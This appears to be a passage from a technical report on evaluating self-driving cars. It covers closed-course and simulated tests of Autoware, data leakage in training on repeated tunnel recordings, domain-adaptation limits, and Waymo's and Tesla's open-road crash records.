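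The measure covers only the shape of the roads and ignores lanes, road width, hills, signals, weather and pedestrians. No self-driving car drove anywhere in the study, so Chen and colleagues go too far in claiming that the measure provides a solid connection between performance on a proving ground and expected performance on public streets. A high score means only that testers could stage the encounters there, not that they did or that a car that passed would drive well elsewhere. The measure is better at showing which encounters a site can't stage. A one-way, single-lane tunnel would presumably score well for one car following another and very badly for paths that cross.

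### Virtual traffic around a real car

A few robots can't reproduce the traffic at a busy junction, so at Mcity, Liu and colleagues simulated the traffic on a computer while a real car drove round the empty track. The real car could hit a virtual one without being damaged. The simulation received the real car's position so that the virtual cars could respond to it, and sent their positions back to the real car. The track's traffic lights matched those in the simulation.

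Liu and colleagues fitted a Lincoln MKZ with Autoware for this test. Testers can insert the virtual cars into the camera images, so that the software has to detect them, or send it a list of their positions. The researchers sent the list, so Autoware had perfect information about every other vehicle, and the test covered only its decisions and the car's physical response. In one run, the Lincoln entered a junction on green while a virtual car ran the red light. The Lincoln slowed but still collided with it. Liu and colleagues describe the crashes on the track as consistent with those in simulation but don't give a crash rate for the track.

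The Mcity tests covered detection and complex traffic, but on different cars. The Tesla had to detect a dummy with its own cameras, but it faced only one scripted road user at a time. The Lincoln dealt with a town full of cars that responded to it, but did not have to detect them. Neither test shows how a car handles both tasks at once, as it must on a street. Outside testers probably could not have run the Lincoln's test on the Tesla, since they would have needed a way to feed data into Tesla's software.

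### Making rare dangers common

Dangerous situations are rare in realistic virtual traffic, as they are in real traffic. Part I addresses this with a method from earlier work by Feng, Liu and colleagues. At each moment, for every action a nearby driver might take, the simulator multiplies the chance that a human would do it by the chance that it would lead to a crash. It adds up the results for each driver, picks the driver with the highest total, and makes that driver much more likely to do something dangerous, while everyone else drives normally. Afterwards, a statistical correction reduces the weight of each crash in proportion to this increase, much as importance weighting corrects the mix of test miles.

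Suppose real drivers run a certain red light once in 100,000 approaches, and the simulator makes them do it once in ten. Red-light running is then 10,000 times too common, so each instance should count as 1/10,000 of an event. In 1,000 simulated approaches, about 100 drivers run the light. If the car under test crashes in 20 of those cases, the corrected total is 20/10,000, or 0.002 crashes in 1,000 approaches, which equals one crash in 500,000 approaches. At the real rate of red-light running, testers would have had to simulate about 500,000 approaches to expect one crash.

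Zhao and Peng claimed that a related method cut the necessary testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000, so 1,000 test miles could replace 300,000 miles or more on the road. But they had tried it in only two situations, following another car and responding to a car cutting in. The 1,000 miles would provide no information about cyclists beyond what the researchers had put into the model.

The correction is also only as accurate as the estimate of how humans behave. If drivers actually run that red light once in 20,000 approaches, the true crash rate is five times the calculated one. Liu and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, which is true relative to their simulated traffic, but that traffic may not match real traffic.

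The researchers gave each virtual driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjusted the rates of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled the local one. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the model had been adjusted to fit crash statistics.

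### What the tests found in Autoware

Autoware completed around 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity in this traffic. Its corrected crash rate was about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The rate on a real street could be quite different. As on the track, the software received the exact positions of other vehicles instead of having to detect them, so it could do worse with real sensors. Real drivers might also avoid some of the crashes. But a moderate error in the simulation couldn't account for a factor of 1,000. Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues note that its results may not match those of commercial systems such as Waymo's.

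The laps also revealed faults that nobody had set out to test. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes stopped and stayed stuck after steering away from a car that was edging in. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a staged test could easily have missed it. The researchers reported it, and Autoware's developers fixed it. At a junction, the car stopped on a green light because the software didn't take traffic lights into account when predicting other cars' movements, and so predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light.

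Autoware passed 6 of the 14 staged situations in both the 2025 and the 2026 versions of the study. Four of the six were the same in both versions: following a car, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, avoiding a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light. The table below shows the results for the other ten situations. The 2025 column counts a situation as failed if any of its three runs ended in a collision, while the 2026 column gives the share of all runs that ended in a collision.

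| Situation | Cases failed (2025) | Runs with a collision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Car in the next lane drifts over | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts over | 51 of 51 | 71% |
| Oncoming car turns left across its path | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 2.6% |
| Another car turns right into its path | 39 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Autoware turns right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
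| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 55 of 74 | 46% |

Autoware passed six of the 14 tests both times, but four of the verdicts changed. It went from failing to passing on cut-ins and drifting cars, and from passing to failing on left turns and joining roundabouts. The researchers had changed the number of cases for cut-ins and left turns, which may explain some of the difference. But they used 40 cases for joining a roundabout both times and still got different verdicts. The total is therefore a poor summary of what Autoware can do. Its trouble with pedestrians away from crosswalks is a much firmer finding, since it appeared in both versions and in most cases.

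The left turns also show how easily a short test can miss a fault. Autoware collided in 7 of 273 runs, so a random sample of ten runs would have had about a 77% chance of including no collisions. The Tesla had no collisions in its ten cases at Mcity.

### An hour on the track and an hour in the tunnel

An hour of staged runs on a track gives far more evidence about whether a car stops for a person in its path than an hour in a tunnel. Suppose a crew can complete a run every five minutes, or 12 an hour. The Loop recorded about two intrusions a month in the years before the self-driving tests. Even if every intrusion had put a person in front of a self-driving car, the whole fleet would have needed six months to collect 12 examples, all at different speeds and distances. As in the earlier example, 12 staged runs could locate the car's stopping limit to within 1 m, which no number of ordinary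 laps would do.

Tunnel laps are better than staged runs for finding faults that arise without a staged trigger. Suppose a car brakes for no reason once every 200 miles. Ten cars that each average 15 miles an hour, including stops, would together produce one such fault about every 80 minutes. A track crew staging twelve 200 m runs an hour covers only about 1.5 miles in that time, so it would need more than 130 hours. Laps are also better for showing what happens as dirt builds up on the cameras, or whether the car loses track of its position beside a particular stretch of wall.

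An hour of either kind of testing reveals little about a car's overall crash rate on open roads. Staged tests can quickly show that a car is bad at something, but showing that it is good enough takes a great many passes. After 12 passes without a hit, the car could still have a 22% chance of hitting the dummy each time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Sixty passes without a hit, which would take five hours, would reduce that limit to about 5%. If a street produced one such encounter every 10,000 miles, a 5% chance would mean five pedestrians hit per million miles, more than six times the American rate for all reported injuries in 2013.

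## Tunnel recordings as data for training and testing driving models

Trips through a tunnel also produce recordings, which developers can use to train driving software or to test a new version without driving the car. If the recordings could prepare a car for city streets, tunnel trips would be more useful than their crash record suggests. The recordings' usefulness depends on how much they vary and how closely they resemble city streets.

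### What a thousand laps contain

End-to-end driving software is a neural network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Developers often train it by imitation. They give the network an image, compare its planned path with the one a human driver took, and adjust the network to reduce the difference.

A car that takes ten images a second collects about 1,000 in a mile of tunnel at 35 mph, so a thousand one-mile laps yield about a million. Each image comes with the car's speed and, if a human was driving, a path for the model to imitate. But the path is nearly always the same, and images of one spot on different laps differ mainly in the dirt on the camera and the distance to the car in front. A thousand different one-mile roads would yield about as many images at that speed, with junctions, signs and road users that the tunnel lacks.

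Recordings of interventions are more useful per image than recordings of ordinary laps. When a safety driver takes over, the recording marks a probable error and shows how a human recovered from it. Ordinary driving contains few recoveries because people seldom drift towards a wall, so a network that drifts slightly can reach positions that were not in its training data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) suggest adding examples of recovery for this reason in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Someone has to check each intervention, since drivers also take over out of caution.

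### Why random splits inflate scores

Developers test a model on recordings that they kept out of its training. If they choose individual tunnel images at random for the test, nearly every test image has a close copy in the training set. If 80% of the images go into training, for example, there is a 96% chance that the training set includes at least one of a test image's two neighbours, taken 1.6 m before or after it.

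Keeping each lap whole prevents neighbouring images from the same lap from being split between training and testing. But 800 of the 1,000 laps are in the training set, and they all pass the spot shown in any test image. One of them will usually have an image taken within a few millimetres of the same point along the tunnel. The model can then score well by matching the test image to that training image and reproducing its answer, a problem engineers call leakage.

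Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured the effect of training and testing models in the same places. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. The models had to draw the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from its sensor data. The usual split puts different drives in the training and validation sets, but the drives can cover the same places, and about 80% of the validation samples came from within 5 m of a training sample. When they divided the data by place instead, the best camera-based model's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. With the usual split, one model drew road edges that were completely hidden from its cameras, apparently from memory.

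The researchers also trained that camera-based model on four times as many images from the same drives, with a similar number of training steps. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the usual split but by at most 0.7 points on the split by place, so the extra images made it much better on the streets it had trained on and hardly better elsewhere. This is close to a direct test of what extra laps add.

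Leakage can also be hard to see in an average score. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) describes a mapping model that scored 87.2 on places covered in its training data and 54.0 on places that weren't. About 88% of the validation samples came from covered places, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on familiar places. Only 283 samples came from uncovered places, but the model scored almost the same, 54.7, in a separate test that split the data by place.

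*Polymap* (2025) includes the counterargument that overlap doesn't affect object detection or tracking, because different objects appear on the same road at different times. This only partly holds in a tunnel, where the vehicles change but the walls and lamps behind them don't. A detector could learn to pick out anything that isn't the usual wall, which would work well in the tunnel but badly on a street.

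*Dynamic loss balancing and sequential enhancement for road-safety assessment* (2022) uses 6,413 images of Croatian roads with labels for tunnels and other features. The random split put some consecutive images into separate training and test sets, so a model could recognise a tunnel in the test partly because it had trained on an image from a moment earlier. At least some mapping research has improved on this practice. *MapLightning* (2026) defaults to Lilja and colleagues' split, which separates training and test data by place.

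### How to split tunnel recordings

Naumann and colleagues divided a map into cells and linked all drives that passed through the same cell. They put each linked group entirely into training, validation or testing, while keeping a similar mix of roads, light and weather in each set. In a tunnel loop with a single route, this method would link all the laps into one group, so the whole dataset could be used for training or for testing, but not both.

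The right split therefore depends on what a developer wants to claim.

| Claim | Recordings to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| The model will work in this tunnel next month | Every lap after a cut-off date |
| It will work in another tunnel | Every lap from at least one whole tunnel |
| It will work on city streets | Whole streets or cities; no division of tunnel laps can test this |

Training a model on earlier recordings from a tunnel and testing it on later ones shows whether it can handle new dirt or a replacement lamp. It doesn't show whether the model depends on the tunnel's shape, because the shape is the same in both sets.

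Developers must also avoid using the test set to choose the model. If they try ten versions in the held-out tunnel and report the best score, they have partly fitted the model to that tunnel. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) used a strict procedure. The researchers trained a model in two simulated towns and tested it in two others. They did not use the test towns for training or for choosing which saved version to test.

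### The Ben-David bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how often a model can be wrong after a move from one setting, the source, to another, the target. It applies to models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is in the road:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + best joint error

If the source is a tunnel and the target is a street, the source error is the share of the model's answers that are wrong in the tunnel. More laps can reduce this error or make the estimate more precise.

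The divergence is based on how often two models disagree about tunnel images and how often they disagree about street images. It is the largest difference between those two frequencies for any pair of models that the developer's type of network could produce, so it lies between 0 and 1. Two models that agree about every tunnel image might still disagree about every street image of a cyclist, and the tunnel recordings couldn't show which was right.

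The best joint error is the lowest sum of tunnel error and street error that any single model can achieve. This term is large if similar images need different answers in the two settings. For example, two lights ahead are probably a reflection in a one-way tunnel but an oncoming car on a street at night. A network that recognises the tunnel from its walls could get both right, so the term may be small, but confirming this requires labelled street images.

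If a model has an error of 1% in one tunnel, the divergence from a neighbouring tunnel is 0.04, and the best joint error is 2%, then the model's error in the second tunnel is at most 7%. The divergence between a tunnel and a street would be close to 1, because a network can easily distinguish street images from tunnel images. With a divergence of 0.98 and the other terms unchanged, the limit would be 101%, which is above the highest possible error of 100%.

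With such a limit, the tunnel result guarantees nothing about how the model will perform on the street, although the model could still work there. More laps wouldn't help because they affect only the source error. The limit also applies to wrong answers about images, not to crashes, so even a low limit wouldn't directly limit the crash rate.

### Trained in one place, tested in another

Experiments can measure how much a model's performance falls when it is used in a setting different from the one it was trained in. Researchers have studied this problem for years. For example, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) dealt with making 3D object detectors work across countries.

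*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset of 100,000 short videos, mostly from American drivers. The researchers trained object detectors on 30,000 images each and scored them out of 100. The detector trained on daytime images scored 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on images from other times of day, while the one trained on city streets scored 29.5 there and 26.5 elsewhere.

The city detector did better outside the city than a detector trained on non-city images, which scored only 24.3 there. Crowded streets may contain more examples to learn from. The daytime detector did not do better after dark than a detector trained on non-daytime images, which scored 25.3. Street recordings may therefore prepare a car for tunnel traffic better than tunnel recordings prepare it for street traffic, but that advantage may not extend to the tunnel's lighting.

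Differences between countries can cause stranger mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained in German cities couldn't recognise American traffic signs. The supplement to *BDD100K* (2020) reports that the model also sometimes labelled the sky as a building. It made errors in the lower part of images too, possibly because it had learned the bonnet of the car that collected the German data. A model trained on recordings from identical cars in a tunnel loop could make similar errors.

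More recent experiments cover planned paths as well as detection. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving program, when trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. Path error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and the collision rate is how often the planned path would have hit something in the recording.

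| Test area | Path error (m) | Path error after adaptation (m) | Collision rate (%) | Collision rate after adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Before adaptation, the path error in Singapore was about twice that in Boston, and the collision rate was 10 to 51 times as high. Part of the difference may come from leakage, if the Boston test images show streets that were also in the training data. Traffic in Singapore also drives on the left, which makes this a difficult transfer. But both cities have junctions, pedestrians and traffic lights, whereas a model trained only in a single-lane tunnel would lack examples of most of these.

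*RoCA* (2025) reports a path error of 0.544 m for the same program after the same move from Boston to Singapore. That is lower than the other study's error in Boston, so the two studies must have trained or scored the program differently, which makes comparisons within each study more reliable than comparisons between them.

### Adapting a model to a new place

Domain adaptation means adjusting a model to a new setting, often with unlabelled recordings from it. In the table, the model adapts while running in the new place. This adaptation closed 10% to 36% of the gap in path error and 8% to 46% of the gap in collisions, so more than half of each gap remained in every district.

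The RoCA method instead changes the model's training to improve its performance in unfamiliar cities. This training lowered SparseDrive's path error in Singapore by about 10%, to 0.492 m, and its collision rate by about 16%, to 0.096%, without any adjustment to that city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a reward function to adapt a model from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, with no examples of local human driving. The adapted models did substantially better than the original in both cities.

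These gains are real, but they came from adapting models from one city to another. Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence in the Ben-David bound by making both settings look alike to the model. This could fail between a tunnel and a street, because a model that learns to ignore whatever tunnels lack might also ignore cyclists. Developers would need labelled street recordings to check for this, and they could train the model on those directly.

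### More hours or more roads

Adding more driving data brings diminishing returns, even when the data are varied. Naumann and colleagues trained an end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured the distance between the model's planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's actual position. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error by only 2.6%, from 0.936 m to 0.912 m.

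They fitted a formula to the results, scaled so that the error with 16 hours of data is about 1:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The last term shrinks as the hours increase, but the 0.543 remains. By their estimate, a 1% improvement on the 8,192-hour result would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement would take 273,000. Even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%. Part of this limit comes from the size of the model, since a larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

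An extra hour in the same tunnel would presumably add less than these figures suggest, because the researchers' larger datasets also covered more places. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that adding rare scenarios helps more than adding random ones. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites robotics research by Lin and colleagues, who found steady gains from increasing the variety of environments and objects. Neither finding comes from tunnels, but both suggest that developers should record different situations before recording more laps of the same route.

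An average score can hide improvements in less common maneuvers. In Naumann and colleagues' data, the car was keeping its lane 91.8% of the time. Using three cameras instead of one made almost no difference to the overall error, but it reduced the error in lane changes and turns by 4% to 5%. A developer who had only recordings from a single-lane tunnel could not detect such an improvement in lane changes, because the recordings would contain none.

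Better scores on recordings also didn't guarantee better driving. The researchers tested their models in a simulator, on highways with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at around 1 km once the training data reached 256 hours. A commercial car should do far better than this deliberately simple model, which used no earlier images. But the result is relevant to tunnels because driving through them is mostly lane keeping.

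### Too few dangerous moments

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that ordinary driving contains too few dangerous events for a network to learn from efficiently. At each training step, the software averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng assume that the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so the useful information comes from the rare critical ones.

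If one example in a million is critical, the average over all examples has at least a million times the variance of an average that counts only the critical ones. Random variation then hides the useful adjustment unless the developer has an enormous amount of data. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because dangerous events become rarer.

The factor of a million also depends on the assumption that ordinary examples cause adjustments about as large as critical ones do. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible early in training. Ordinary examples are also useful for teaching ordinary skills, such as keeping to a lane. Developers have already overcome the problem well enough to offer a driverless taxi service in Las Vegas. The argument is strongest against trying to overcome it by collecting uneventful miles.

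Useful examples can be rare in tunnel recordings. If the Vegas Loop's 130 cars each recorded ten images a second for ten hours a day, they would collect about 1.4 billion images a month. If one car recorded each of the two monthly intrusions for ten seconds, 200 of those images, or one in 7 million, would show an intruder.

Developers can select useful moments from recordings instead of training on everything. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what a human driver does with what the software would have done and picks out events of interest. This could suit a tunnel service with human drivers, although they note that the literature gives no details of the method. In an earlier version of the article (2022), they say that crashes alone aren't enough because the software also needs near misses to learn which responses work.

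Another remedy is to add the missing variety artificially. *CityGen* (2026) describes software that uses a detailed map and sample images to generate scenes in the style of a new city, and reports consistent improvements on several driving tasks. Similar software could change the colour of a tunnel's lamps or add a person to the roadway. But it would need other data to generate a realistic person, since the tunnel recordings contain few people.

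A car can also use a detector that warns when an image differs too much from the training data. One design compares the network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of training images and warns if even the closest match is too different. In a tunnel, the car could respond to a warning by slowing down for a skateboarder it can't identify, or by saving the images for engineers to label.

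Detection is also difficult because dangerous images are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of dangerous images and 1% of ordinary ones. If one image in a million is dangerous, there will be more than 10,000 false alarms for each correct one. Requiring several flagged images in a row would remove some false alarms, but not those caused by a strange reflection that lasts several seconds. A detector that had only tunnel images for comparison would flag almost everything on a street. That would be a good reason to keep the driving software off there, but it wouldn't help the car drive.

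### Where tunnel recordings help

Tunnel recordings are most useful for training and testing models on tunnel driving, which is scarce in at least one large public dataset. According to the BDD100K supplement, 206 of the roughly 99,500 images with a scene label show tunnels, compared with 61,960 that show city streets. A one-mile lap would yield about five times as many tunnel images, though all from one tunnel.

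The scarcity also makes it hard to measure how well detectors work in tunnels. Yu and colleagues give detection scores for city and non-city images, and for day and non-day images, but not for tunnels. *Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* (Heidecker, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) adds labels to about 80,000 of the images, including whether each shows a tunnel. These labels would allow detectors to be tested separately on tunnel images, but the description of the dataset includes no tunnel score.

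*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), a study of vehicle detection, leaves tunnels out of its comparison of road types because it had too few images of them. Each road type needed at least 200 images in each of the training, validation and test sets, or 600 in total, and there were only 206 tunnel images. A smaller test would be possible but imprecise. If a detector found the car ahead in 18 of 20 tunnel images, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 68% to 99%.

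Memorizing the route helps a car that will always use the same tunnel. Lilja and colleagues' gain of up to 24.9 points was misleading as a measure of performance in new places, but it suggests that extra recordings can help a model on roads it was trained on. The developer still has to test the model on later dates, because one that relies on a memorized route may fail when someone moves a barrier or replaces a lamp.

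Recordings of repeated trips through a tunnel entrance can also help driving models handle changes in light. The road stays the same while the sun, clouds and wet surfaces change, so the recordings show the transition at many levels of brightness. A model trained on them might also do better at underpasses and car parks, but developers would have to test it at ones it hadn't trained on.

Near-identical laps are particularly useful for regression tests, which check whether a software update has made anything worse. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare the results image by image. If the old version detects the car ahead in 99% of images from one bend and the new one in 97%, the difference must come from the software, because the images are the same. As in the Volkswagen experiment with distorted images, a replay can't show where the new version would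 have steered the car next, so engineers also need to drive the route. They should keep these recordings out of training, or a new version could pass just because it was trained on them.

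## What open-road records add to closed-course results

Tunnel trips, staged tests and recordings all leave out some of what happens on a street, and nobody can list in advance everything they miss. Driverless trips on public roads include those situations at the rate they normally occur. Waymo has published the longest record of such trips. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

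### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would probably have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated driving systems. The human rates come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most (importance weighting by location).

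| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is a small count, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction is wide, about 85% to 99%, even if we treat the benchmark as exact. For crashes with any injury, there were about 182, where human drivers would have had about 1,023, and the interval is about 79% to 85%.

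Waymo's December 2025 figures, which cover 170.7 million miles, also imply three serious crashes. Waymo seems to have had no more in the roughly 100 million miles since then, but the latest count may be too low because Waymo doesn't put a crash in this category until it has the police report.

The reductions differ a lot by type of crash. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The table below gives Waymo's newer counts for the main crash types. The last column is a judgement about whether the crash could easily happen in a one-way, single-lane tunnel.

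| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Possible in a one-lane tunnel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | No |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | Mostly at stations |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | Yes |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | No |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | No |
| Follows from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | Yes |
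| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | No |

The three types marked "yes" make up only 29% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo had about 62% fewer crashes of these types than the human benchmark, and about 91% fewer of all other types. Testing in a tunnel loop would therefore not have shown most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, and it could just as easily fail to show a large disadvantage in another company's cars.

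### Objections to the human benchmark

One objection is that companies report crashes that ordinary drivers would not, which makes driverless cars look worse. In Austin, for example, the city recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while NHTSA's files contained nearly two dozen (Texas Tribune, 2026). Waymo corrects for this by assuming that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

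Comparisons with human drivers can also be wrong because the units differ. A fleet's crash rate counts its vehicles that crash, but national statistics often count crashes, which usually involve more than one vehicle. Waymo notes that in 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the first figure makes it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is. RAND's figure of 190 crashes per 100 million miles also counts crashes rather than vehicles.

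The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, and old cars. A comparison of liability claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so the comparison that would matter most to a careful driver is still missing.

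Some Waymo cars travel empty between rides, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. This can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is about as large.

Readers may also distrust a company's analysis of its own safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provided an outside check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and crashes too minor for an ordinary person to report to the police. For example, they kept any crash that set off an airbag but excluded cases in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. This left 22% of 736 crashes across all companies.

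By this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is close to Waymo's own 82%. Results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo, using a longer period, reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. A city's result can depend heavily on which crashes an analyst counts and over what period.

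IIHS used Waymo's published mileage and couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because they didn't publish theirs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types. Intersection crashes, for instance, make up 39% of the injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark but 8% of Waymo's own. The method covers every company that files reports, but a fleet that crashed ten times as often as humans in every category would have the same mix as humans.

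### Cities, software versions and deaths

Closed-course tests can show how a car responds to a situation. Waymo's open-road record also reflects how often each situation arises, including those nobody thought to stage, and how real people react to the car. But it does this only for the places where the cars drove and the software they were running.

Waymo chose the cities where it drives, and none of them has much snow. It has driven too few freeway miles to compare its safety there with that of human drivers. Some of the figures for individual cities are also weak evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and an equally safe fleet would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The 100% reduction in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, because human drivers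 would have had about ten serious crashes there.

The record also combines many software versions. Recent versions count for more because Waymo drove over a third of the miles in the first half of 2026, but a fault that lasted a few weeks might not be visible in the total. Waymo says it approves new software using other tests and a written safety case, and uses the crash record only afterwards to check whether that process worked.

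Deaths are too rare to compare, even over the distance Waymo has driven. At the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over that distance. Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but doesn't list them separately. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, Waymo would need 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than it has driven, to show that its death rate is no higher than average.

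### Tesla on streets and in tunnels

Tesla started its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the front seat. In July 2026 it said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By September it claimed one million unsupervised miles (Electrek, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). That month it also put the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, on Austin's streets (Condon, 2026, *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*). The cars in the Las Vegas tunnels still had human drivers.

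A million miles is a short record for a claim about injuries. Even if a fleet drove that far without an injury crash, the 95% upper limit on its injury-crash rate would be 3 per million miles, just under Waymo's estimate of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin. Over 380,000 miles, a fleet with the same rate as those drivers would have a 29% chance of having no injury crashes.

It is also unclear whether the record was clean. In July, Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" without defining "notable". According to Smart Cities Dive, an executive said that any reports had involved other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas. Electrek reports that Tesla at first moved its safety drivers into a chase car, so someone may still have been watching during some of the early unsupervised miles.

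Crash reports to NHTSA don't settle the matter. Particle News, which summarises other outlets, cites 14 reported crashes over about 800,000 Robotaxi miles in Austin. Many of those miles presumably had a safety driver, since *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) puts paid rides at about 2.4 million miles by July 2026, over six times the unsupervised total. The 14 crashes may also include minor contacts, so it would be wrong to compare them with Waymo's injury crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that such counts depend on how far and where a system drives as well as how it behaves.

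Tesla's software worked without a driver on streets before it did in the tunnels, even though tunnel traffic is easier. This could mean that the software has particular trouble in tunnels, but the two services differ in other ways that could also explain the order.

Tesla runs Robotaxi itself, while Boring runs the Loop and needs the convention authority's consent to remove the drivers. Tesla faced fewer obstacles in Texas, which in 2017 barred cities from regulating self-driving cars and didn't require companies to get state authorisation to carry passengers until the end of May 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. Tesla also has more to gain from driverless cars in six cities than from replacing the drivers of 130 cars in Las Vegas.

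The software may differ too. Boring's first tests used the version that ordinary Tesla owners have, and it is unclear from accounts of the Loop whether its cars later received the Robotaxi version. Finally, although a tunnel can be easier to drive in, a stalled car in a single-lane tunnel blocks every car behind it, while traffic on a street can often go around it.

Tesla could have had many reasons for the order in which it removed its drivers, so that order is weak evidence of how well its software drives in tunnels. The street miles are better evidence, at least for keeping a lane and following another car, which are probably harder in ordinary traffic. But we can't tell from them whether the tunnels' lamps still interfere with the cameras.

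### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stay stopped until the lights go off or the bus moves on. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. A tunnel loop has no school buses, so it couldn't have produced this failure.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which had caused no known trouble with school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it out of the way.

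Millions of safe miles under the previous version did not reveal the fault, because it arose from an old feature combined with a new one. The first case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet received the release. The car slowed to 5 mph and kept going while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

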